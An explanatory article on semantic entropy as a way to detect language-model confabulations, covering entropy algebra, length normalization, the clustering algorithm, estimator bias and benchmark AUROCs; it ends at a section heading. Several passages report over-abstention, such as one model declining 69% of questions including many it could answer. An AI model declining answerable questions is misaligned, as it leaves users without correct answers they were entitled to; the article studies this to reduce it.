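# Why making language models say "I don't know" suppresses correct answers, and how doubt about meaning is told apart from variation in wording

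## How language models answer, decline to answer and are scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting what comes next. When asked a factual question, it usually produces a fluent answer, whether or not the answer is right. People who build products on these models would often prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. One way to get this is to add a filter, a program that estimates how uncertain the model is about the question and replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the estimate is too high.

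Such a filter can also remove correct answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked Meta's model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction covers refineries, power generation, mills and manufacturing plants. The model correctly answered that it was the industrial sector. They had it answer the same question several more times, and every reply gave the industrial sector again (once as "heavy industrial"). Only the wording differed. One reply began "All the above", and another repeated the whole list of plants. An uncertainty measure computed over exact wording was high enough to class the answer as a probable invention, so a filter built on that measure would have withheld it.

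### Tokens, sampling and the probability of an answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond to words. Words in other languages are split more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. The network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. In the book's simplified example, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" is added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

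The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", then the sequence "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For an answer s made of N tokens, in reply to a question x:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_N | s₁ … s_N₋₁, x)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so long answers end up with small probabilities even when each token was close to certain. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer a probability of about 0.35. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, though they concede that the correction has little theoretical justification.

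A program that always picks the most probable token will produce the same text every time. Most systems instead sample the next token, drawing it at random in proportion to its probability, so a second run can produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how much the text varies. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and low temperatures shift probability towards the most probable token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with the four tokens above, "All" has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1, while at temperature 100 each of the four tokens has probability 0.25.

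Experiments on uncertainty use both ends of this range. Farquhar and colleagues generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which they graded as the model's best attempt, and ten more at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied. Outside researchers can't always repeat this on current commercial models. For example, OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature as a setting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

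### Entropy, and two kinds of wrong answer

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Farquhar and colleagues give a medical case with two outcomes. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Suppose each comes up half the time. The entropy is then 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. With a split of 90 to 10 it is 0.47 bits, and if the model gives the same answer every time it is zero.

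Entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. If a model has four equally likely phrasings of one answer, the entropy is 2 bits when every distinct string is an outcome, but zero when only distinct meanings count. String entropy, which papers often call "naive" or "predictive" entropy, measures the spread over exact token sequences, and semantic entropy measures the spread over distinct meanings. The replies about refineries had high string entropy and low semantic entropy because they differed only in wording.

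The sotorasib answers are examples of what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. The answers to their question about stard10, a protein that carries lipids, are a clearer example. LLaMA 2 Chat said in one sample that stard10 regulates a signaling pathway, in another that it is part of the machinery of cell migration, and in a third that it regulates meiosis.

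A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will repeat it in sample after sample, so entropy stays near zero. No measure based purely on disagreement between samples can detect such consistent errors. Benchmark experiments mostly grade answers as right or wrong, so an entropy measure is penalized for missing consistent errors as well as confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat their benchmark results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations.

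### The rule for declining

An abstention rule consists of a score and a threshold. The score c represents the system's confidence in its answer to a particular question. The system gives the answer if c is at least the threshold t and declines otherwise. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers scores including entropy (with the sign reversed, since high entropy means low confidence), percentages that models write next to their answers, and the output of classifiers trained on a network's internal activity.

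The confidence a system should need before answering depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. An answer with probability c of being right scores c − p(1 − c) on average, which is above zero only when c is greater than p/(1 + p). With a penalty of 9 points the system should answer only above 90% confidence, and with a penalty of 1 point, above 50%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that several of the best-known benchmarks have no penalty. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average, compared with 0 for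 declining.

Chatbots also turn down requests for reasons unrelated to confidence. A model that won't explain how to build a weapon may well be able to give correct instructions. Wen and colleagues call this "abstention" too, along with declining questions that nobody could answer because they are ambiguous or lack necessary information. Ravikumar separates safety refusals from abstention because they follow from a policy and would distort a measure of capability if evaluators counted them in it. The distinction also matters for over-abstention, because better uncertainty estimates wouldn't fix an overcautious safety policy. In the narrower sense, abstention means declining because the answer may be wrong, and refusal means turning down a request as harmful.

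### The questions and the grades

A few sets of short factual questions recur throughout this research:

- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, asks about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, such as which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009.
- Natural Questions, from Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, asks what real people typed into Google Search. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) describes an open version without the accompanying documents, limited to questions with short answers ("What does the zip in zip code stand for?").
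- SimpleQA, from Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, asks 4,326 obscure questions with a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

TriviaQA and Natural Questions have become too easy to separate the best models (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). *SimpleQA Verified*, from the same paper, offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, which had wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Models are also improving on the cleaned set. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

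In SimpleQA, a second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that includes a wrong guess is graded incorrect even if the guess is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply that names him but adds an unsure guess that Virgil van Dijk also scored is graded incorrect. When Haas and colleagues had the model grade the same replies ten times, soft refusals and hedges were among the kinds of reply it graded least consistently.

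### Coverage and errors

Suppose a model that must answer 100 questions gets 60 right and 40 wrong. An abstention rule then withholds 40 of the answers, 25 wrong and 15 right. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is now 60%. Of the 60 remaining answers, 15 are wrong, so the error rate among answered questions falls from 40% to 25%. The 15 correct answers withheld, a quarter of the model's original 60, are called over-abstentions.

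Error rate or coverage alone can mislead, because a system can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing, and full coverage by never declining. For example, in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra was right on 54% of the questions it answered, while the other seven models were right on between 26% and 38% of theirs. But Astra declined 69% of all the questions, including 63% of those where a valid option was available.

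That 63% overstates the number of correct answers lost, because it includes questions on which Astra would have chosen a wrong option. The usual formula for over-abstention in the survey by Wen and colleagues also counts such questions, since it divides the number of answerable questions a system declines by the total number of answerable questions. To count lost correct answers directly, an experimenter has to grade the answers the system held back.

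Coverage also depends heavily on how the question is worded. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, updated in August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions when given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI then added an instruction to guess and told the models that wrong answers carried no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

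### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that they consistently overstated it. They also tested calibration by asking each question 100 times and comparing the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two roughly agreed. They grouped the 100 answers by matching strings, which is reasonably safe for a bare name or date but would count a reworded sentence as a different answer.

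Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0.5 on average.

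A score can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated, but because all the answers tie, its AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold on it can only accept every answer or reject every answer. A badly calibrated score can also discriminate perfectly. If a score gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would remove every error and keep every correct answer.

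An abstention rule needs discrimination first. Calibration helps set the threshold, because the p/(1 + p) formula assumes that c is a real probability. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.80, the wrong answer outscores the right one in about a fifth of right-wrong pairs, so a threshold strict enough to reject those wrong answers will also reject correct ones.

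## Why wording inflates entropy, and how entropy over meanings is computed

A right answer can get a lower confidence score than a wrong one simply because it can be phrased in more ways. For scores based on string entropy, short algebra gives the exact size of this effect.

### Splitting entropy into meaning and wording

Every reply has a meaning and a wording, and it helps to treat these as two successive choices. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, required of any measure of uncertainty that the total stay the same when someone breaks one choice into two. His example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can reach the same three outcomes by choosing between two branches with probability 1/2 each and then, in one branch only, choosing again with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropies add up as

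H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

where the ½ is there because the further choice comes up only half the time. With natural logarithms this is 1.01 = 0.69 + 0.32. Most papers on semantic entropy use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One bit is 0.69 nats, and all the entropies below are in nats.

Shannon's general rule is that the entropy of a pair equals the entropy of one member plus the average entropy of the other once the first is known. If C is the meaning of a reply and S is its exact string of tokens, then

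H(C, S) = H(C) + H(S | C)

Suppose each string has only one meaning as a reply to the question. Anyone who knows the string then knows the meaning too, so the pair is no more uncertain than the string alone, and H(C, S) = H(S). Therefore

H(S) = H(C) + H(S | C)

or, in words, string entropy equals semantic entropy plus wording entropy. To get the wording entropy, one takes the entropy of the phrasings within each meaning and averages these, weighting each meaning by its probability. It can't be negative, so string entropy is never lower than semantic entropy. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states the same inequality as a lemma about messages that have synonyms.

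The assumption that each string has one meaning can fail. "Georgia", as an answer to where somebody was born, could mean the country or the American state. When strings are ambiguous, the exact formula is H(S) = H(C) + H(S | C) − H(C | S), where the last term subtracts the doubt about meaning that remains after reading the string. Programs that compute semantic entropy put each answer into exactly one group, so the two-term formula still holds for their results, but they may put an ambiguous answer in the wrong group.

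Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy for language models, give a small example. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The three entropies are:

- strings: −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.943
- meanings: −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325
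- wording: 0.9 × H(5/9, 4/9) = 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618

About two thirds of the string entropy comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Kuhn and colleagues compare this with a model that answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same three probabilities. Its string entropy is also 0.94, and its semantic entropy is the same because all three answers mean different things. String entropy is therefore the same for a model that puts 90% of its probability on Paris and one that puts 50% on it.

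### How wording leads to wrong abstentions

Suppose a model always answers the earlier question about refineries correctly, but in eight equally likely phrasings. Its string entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. Asked for the target of sotorasib, it answers KRAS G12C half the time and KRAS G12D the other half, with the same wording each time, so its string entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. A filter that declines whenever string entropy is above 1 will withhold the answer about refineries, which is certain to be right, and give the answer about sotorasib, which is right only half the time.

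The refinery question has the higher score, so any threshold low enough to block the sotorasib answer also blocks the refinery answer. Semantic entropy is 0 for the refinery question and still 0.69 for the sotorasib question, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the sotorasib answer.

Wording entropy distorts the ranking of questions because it varies from question to question, not because it is large. If it were 1.5 for every question, string entropy would always equal semantic entropy plus 1.5. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, and an operator could correct for the wording by raising the threshold by 1.5. But a question about what a protein does leaves much more room for rephrasing than one that calls for a year. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", the answers averaged 96 characters with a standard deviation of 70, so the room for rephrasing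 varied widely even under one instruction.

If a model varied its wording more when it was wrong, wording entropy would carry some information about errors, and removing it would make them harder to detect. Algebra can't establish whether this happens, but it does show that a string-entropy filter penalizes questions where the model has one answer and many ways of phrasing it.

Other measures of disagreement have a similar problem. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, examines scores that average the semantic distance between pairs of sampled answers. Two paraphrases usually have a small but nonzero distance, so these scores also mix differences in wording with differences in meaning.

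### Answer length and length normalization

Length is one of the main reasons wording entropy varies. Shannon's rule also applies token by token, so the entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the average next-token entropies at each position. If each position contributes 0.2 nats, a 5-token answer has an entropy of 1 nat and a 30-token answer has an entropy of 6 nats.

The usual correction is length normalization, the averaging of log-probabilities mentioned earlier. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used it for uncertainty over whole sequences, and much later work took it from them. In place of the probability P(s | x) of an answer with N tokens, it uses

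P(s | x)^(1/N)

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each then score 0.9 instead of 0.35.

The best argument for length normalization is that it often works. In machine translation and speech recognition, Malinin and Gales found that it improved the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs in every comparison but one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, suggest two possible reasons. A network may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which makes the probability of long answers too low. Also, tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a string is a rough guide to how rare that string is in general, and dividing by length partly corrects for this rarity.

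Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalization as an assumption that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. This is sometimes roughly true, but a model that produces a long sentence when it should reply with a name may well be less likely to be right, and normalization discards that clue. In their experiments, normalization made a large difference on CoQA, where questions about a supplied passage have both short and long reference answers. It made none on TriviaQA, where reference answers are nearly always a word or a short phrase. The exception that Malinin and Gales found also fits this argument. Their system was mostly copying its input, and the sign of an error was a single token that it failed to copy. Longer sentences had more chances of such a failure, and averaging over the whole sentence diluted that sign.

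Mathematics problems give stronger evidence against it. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Potraghloo, Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) compared the sum of each solution's token entropies with their average, for four models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the sum had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.87, and the average between 0.39 and 0.71. The lowest score, 0.39 for a Llama model, is worse than guessing. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the sum did better for two models and the average for the other two.

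Much of the sum's advantage on MATH500 probably comes from length. Ranking solutions by length alone gave AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.85 there, but only from 0.48 to 0.63 on GSM8K. For the Llama model on MATH500, length alone reached 0.85, close to the summed entropy's 0.87. *TokUR* (2025) reports a similar pattern on three sets of mathematics problems, where length alone was a competitive signal and normalization lowered the AUROC of both plain log-likelihood and the paper's own score. The effect of normalizing varied with the method, however. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) adds that normalization can introduce a new bias. Whether to normalize therefore depends on whether long answers to the questions at hand are more often wrong, which an operator can check on a sample of graded answers.

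Normalizing by length doesn't remove wording entropy either. Suppose the eight phrasings about refineries have ten tokens each. Their string entropy per token is 2.08/10, or 0.21. If the rival answers about sotorasib are single tokens, their normalized entropy is still 0.69, so the sotorasib question correctly ranks as more doubtful, but only because its answers are short. If the model instead states those answers in ten-token sentences that differ only in the last token, their normalized entropy drops to 0.07, and the refinery question again ranks as more doubtful.

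### Why the likeliest string has the same problem

A simpler confidence score is the probability of the most likely string. Wording affects this score too, because phrasings of the same answer split its probability. In the example about France, the top string has probability 0.5, although the model gives Paris 0.9. Each of the eight phrasings about refineries has probability 0.125, while each rival answer about sotorasib has 0.5, so this score also ranks the two questions in the wrong order.

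The difference in probability between the two most likely strings is no more reliable, since the second may be a paraphrase of the first. Kuhn and colleagues tested this difference as an uncertainty score on CoQA and found it little better than guessing. When they inspected the answers, the difference was often about the same for two paraphrases as for two conflicting answers.

Holtzman and colleagues had described this splitting two years earlier, in multiple-choice tests, and called it surface form competition. In such tests, a language model's answer is commonly taken to be the option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In one of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is correct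 but isn't an option, leaving so little for the rare phrase "Whirlpool bath" that "Puddle" can get a higher probability. In another, GPT-3 correctly gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:", so that rare phrases aren't ranked lower merely for being rare. This gave the best or joint best accuracy on most of their datasets for every GPT-2 and GPT-3 model they tried. It also doesn't require a list of synonyms, which could never cover every way of saying something.

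To test whether competition between phrasings was the cause, they used COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, and reversed the questions so that GPT-3 scored the effect given each cause. One item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the original direction, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and the nearly equivalent "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In the reversed direction, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either time. The scored string was now the same for every option, so the scores no longer depended on how common each option's phrasing was.

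They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability did badly, but their accuracy figures on the reversed questions only partly support this. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability for four of the eight model sizes, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest GPT-3, where it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings of the same answer can change a multiple-choice result. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and the remaining 0.10 is spread over strings that aren't options. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". Competition can't change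 the choice when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. The researchers found that listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples was enough to rule out an effect on at least 95% of questions for models trained to follow instructions. But moving probability onto the options didn't always improve accuracy, and for some models trained only to predict text, accuracy fell substantially.

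Every additional phrasing raises string entropy and brings the question closer to the entropy threshold, whereas a multiple-choice answer changes only if the top two options switch order. Free-form questions also have no list of options to put in the prompt. The remaining solution is to add together the probabilities of phrasings that mean the same thing, which requires a way to identify them.

### The algorithm, step by step

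The procedure in the 2023 and 2024 papers has five steps.

1. **Sample about ten answers to the question.** Farquhar and colleagues draw each token from the 50 likeliest candidates, cut down further to the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability. Sampling settings change the distribution, so the entropy describes the model together with its settings. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, since higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers.

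2. **Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions.** One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. One direction isn't enough, because "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France" but not the reverse, and an answer that is more specific than another says something more.

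3. **Group the answers greedily.** The first answer starts a meaning cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two entail each other, and otherwise starts a new cluster with it.

4. **Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster.** In the example about France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" together have 0.9.

5. **Compute the entropy of the cluster probabilities.** For 0.9 and 0.1 this gives 0.33.

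The entailment test has to include the question. "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so it entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues join the question to each answer before passing the pair to DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter network trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and ask it for one of the same three labels.

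Comparing each new answer with one member of each cluster is enough if, whenever A means the same as B and B means the same as C, A also means the same as C. The classifier can make mistakes, so its judgments may not follow this rule, and the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it wasn't noticeable in practice.

Adding up probabilities in step 4 has a subtler weakness. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that Kuhn and colleagues add the probabilities of only the unique answers sampled in a cluster, which are a small subset of all possible strings. Variation in wording can therefore still inflate the entropy somewhat. Suppose one meaning has eight phrasings at 0.1 each and a rival meaning has a single phrasing at 0.2. Ten samples will on average include only about five of the eight phrasings, so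 the first meaning's total comes to about 0.52 instead of 0.8. If the rival also comes up, the two shares after rescaling are 0.72 and 0.28, and the entropy is 0.59 instead of 0.50. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* instead uses the share of samples in each cluster, counting repeats, which doesn't depend on how many phrasings a meaning has.

### Two formulas for the entropy

The 2023 and 2024 papers define semantic entropy identically but estimate it differently. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues print in 2023, for |C| clusters, is

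SE ≈ −(1/|C|) × (log P(C₁) + log P(C₂) + …)

This is a plain average over clusters, in which a cluster with probability 0.1 counts as much as one with 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues instead weight each logarithm by the probability of its cluster:

SE ≈ −(P(C₁) log P(C₁) + P(C₂) log P(C₂) + …)

They also rescale the cluster probabilities to add up to 1. For two meanings, the formulas give:

| Probabilities of the two meanings | 2023 formula as printed | 2024 formula |
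|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.06 |

The entropy of two outcomes can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so 1.20 and 2.31 are impossible. The printed formula also ranks uncertainty backwards. A model that is 99% sure of its answer scores as more than three times as uncertain as one that is evenly split, provided the stray answer turns up among the samples. A filter using this formula would decline questions because of a single odd sample.

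Kuhn and colleagues describe their formula as unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average. That would be true of an average over samples, where likely meanings get more weight because they come up more often. If nine of ten samples say Paris and one says London, the average includes the logarithm of 0.9 nine times and the logarithm of 0.1 once, which gives an entropy of 0.33. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses this version, keeping repeated samples in the average.

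In a blog post about the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that the weighted formula gave much better results than the older average, though in theory the two should have the same expected value. The expected values match if the older average runs over samples, but not if it counts each cluster once. They also fixed bugs in how the 2023 code handled tokens, which had made the original results much worse. The scores in the 2023 paper are therefore a poor guide to how well the current method works.

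Length normalization makes the rescaling necessary because, as *MARS* (2024) notes, normalized scores aren't a real probability distribution. Suppose "It's Paris" has three tokens and "Paris" and "London" have one each. Normalization raises the score of "It's Paris" from 0.4 to 0.74, so the Paris cluster adds up to 1.24. Because that is above 1, its logarithm is positive, and the cluster would subtract from the entropy. Dividing by the total of 1.34 turns the clusters into 0.93 and 0.07, with an entropy of 0.27. That is close to the true value of 0.33, but it differs because one phrasing is longer.

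### Counting samples instead of adding probabilities

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version of semantic entropy, in which the probability of a cluster is simply its share of the samples. If ten answers fall into clusters of seven, two and one, then

SE ≈ −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

Counting the sampled answers that share each meaning requires no length normalization. In experiments, it performed about as well as using probabilities. With unlimited samples, the share of answers with each meaning would match the model's real distribution over meanings.

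With only a few samples, the discrete version can take only a few values. Five answers can split into clusters in seven ways, from all in one cluster to all separate, so there are seven possible scores. Ten answers allow 42 splits. Every question on which all the samples agree scores zero, so no threshold can separate these questions.

Counting also tends to give too low an entropy, because the samples can miss some meanings. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will miss it, and the estimate is then zero when the true value is 0.33. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the average shortfall, (r − 1)/2n, where r is the number of possible outcomes and n is the number of samples, assumed to be large. With three meanings and ten samples, this comes to about 0.1. *SENECA* (2026), which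 proposes its own correction for small samples, notes that no method of estimating entropy from samples is unbiased in general.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the shortfall on five models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. They took the probability-based entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that the discrete version with ten samples was too low on average. The corrections they tested come from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not seen. Meanings that appear only once are a sign that others are missing. In the split of seven, two and one, one answer in ten has a meaning that appears only once, so the sampled meanings are estimated to cover 90% of the distribution. An existing correction by Chao and Shen multiplies the shares by 0.9 and gives extra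 weight to rare clusters, which raises the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.00.

McCabe and colleagues' own variant, which estimates the number of meanings differently, had a lower squared error than the uncorrected version for every model and dataset they tested. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, it cut the error for Gemma-3-12B from 1.79 to 0.69.

Unlike wording entropy, the shortfall makes the model look too sure, so a filter with a fixed threshold will let through some answers it should have withheld. The shortfall is largest for questions with many possible meanings. These usually have high estimates anyway, so the error mostly narrows the gap between doubtful and settled questions rather than reversing their order.

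### What the calculation costs

Generating the samples takes the most computing power. Kuhn and colleagues tested up to 20 answers per question and found no significant improvement beyond ten. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues consider about five enough, and estimate that the whole calculation, including the comparisons, takes roughly ten times the computing power of a single answer.

The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers disagree. If all ten answers agree, the greedy procedure compares each of the other nine with the first. Each comparison tests entailment in both directions, so this takes 18 calls. Two clusters take at most 34 calls, and ten answers with ten different meanings take 90, because the procedure must compare all 45 pairs. Most questions are near the low end. Kuhn and colleagues' largest model produced an average of 1.9 distinct meanings in ten samples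 on the TriviaQA questions it got right and 3.9 on those it got wrong.

The computation each call requires depends on the judge. Kuhn and colleagues report that one comparison with DeBERTa takes much less time than generating a single token with their main model. A general-purpose model such as GPT-3.5 requires more computation per call. Even with a small judge, the comparisons add up in large experiments. In the experiments for *SENECA*, running the language models took 30 to 35 hours on graphics processors, while grouping the answers by meaning took about three days on an ordinary processor.

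## Benchmark experiments: which uncertainty score best predicts a wrong answer

Algebra shows that differences in wording can make an uncertainty score rank questions in the wrong order, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens with real models. Researchers compare uncertainty scores on questions with known answers. The model answers each question once, usually at a low temperature, and a grader marks that answer right or wrong. The model then answers the same question several more times, and a program computes each score from these samples. Researchers usually report an AUROC for each score. All the scores rank the same graded answers, so differences in AUROC come from the scores and not the model.

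### The founding results

Kuhn and colleagues ran the first such comparison for semantic entropy in 2023. They tested OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The largest model got 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than string entropy with or without length normalization.

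A cruder score, the number of distinct meanings among ten samples, came close on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79. The model gave about twice as many meanings when it was wrong as when it was right. On CoQA the difference was smaller, 1.77 meanings for wrong answers against 1.27 for right ones, and the count had an AUROC of only 0.66. The gap between semantic entropy and normalized string entropy widened as the number of samples grew, which makes sense because extra samples bring in more paraphrases. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since they come from 2022 models and from code with bugs that the group later fixed.

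The grading was also rough. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words it shares with the reference in the same order, was above 0.3. If the reference is "Barack Obama", then "Michelle Obama" counts as right, because half the words match. They report that stricter matching rules gave similar results.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with the revised formula. They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on 400 questions from each of five datasets. Besides TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ, they used SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages, and SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems. They left out the passages, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-4 judged whether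 each answer meant the same as the reference. The average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| String entropy, length-normalized | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the network's internal activity | 0.687 |

String entropy rated the wrong answer as more certain than the right one in about 31% of right-wrong pairs, compared with 21% for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's lead was consistent across model families and sizes, with an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for each.

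The other two methods don't measure entropy. In the first, P(True), the model sees its own sampled answers and judges whether its main answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". The prompt included up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. The second method trains a simple classifier on the network's final internal state, using graded questions. It did worse when those questions came from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no graded examples. P(True) improved with model size, so Farquhar and colleagues expect it to become more competitive on very capable models.

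They also print four examples that compare string entropy with semantic entropy. Only string entropy flagged the earlier question about refineries, while both measures flagged the earlier one about the protein stard10. Neither measure flagged the nearly identical answers about fado, the national music of Portugal. In the fourth example, semantic entropy wrongly flagged a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998, and the program put these in separate clusters, although they were compatible and the reference gave only the year. Grouping by meaning can therefore also cause over-abstention if the groups are too fine.

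### Checking the claims in a biography

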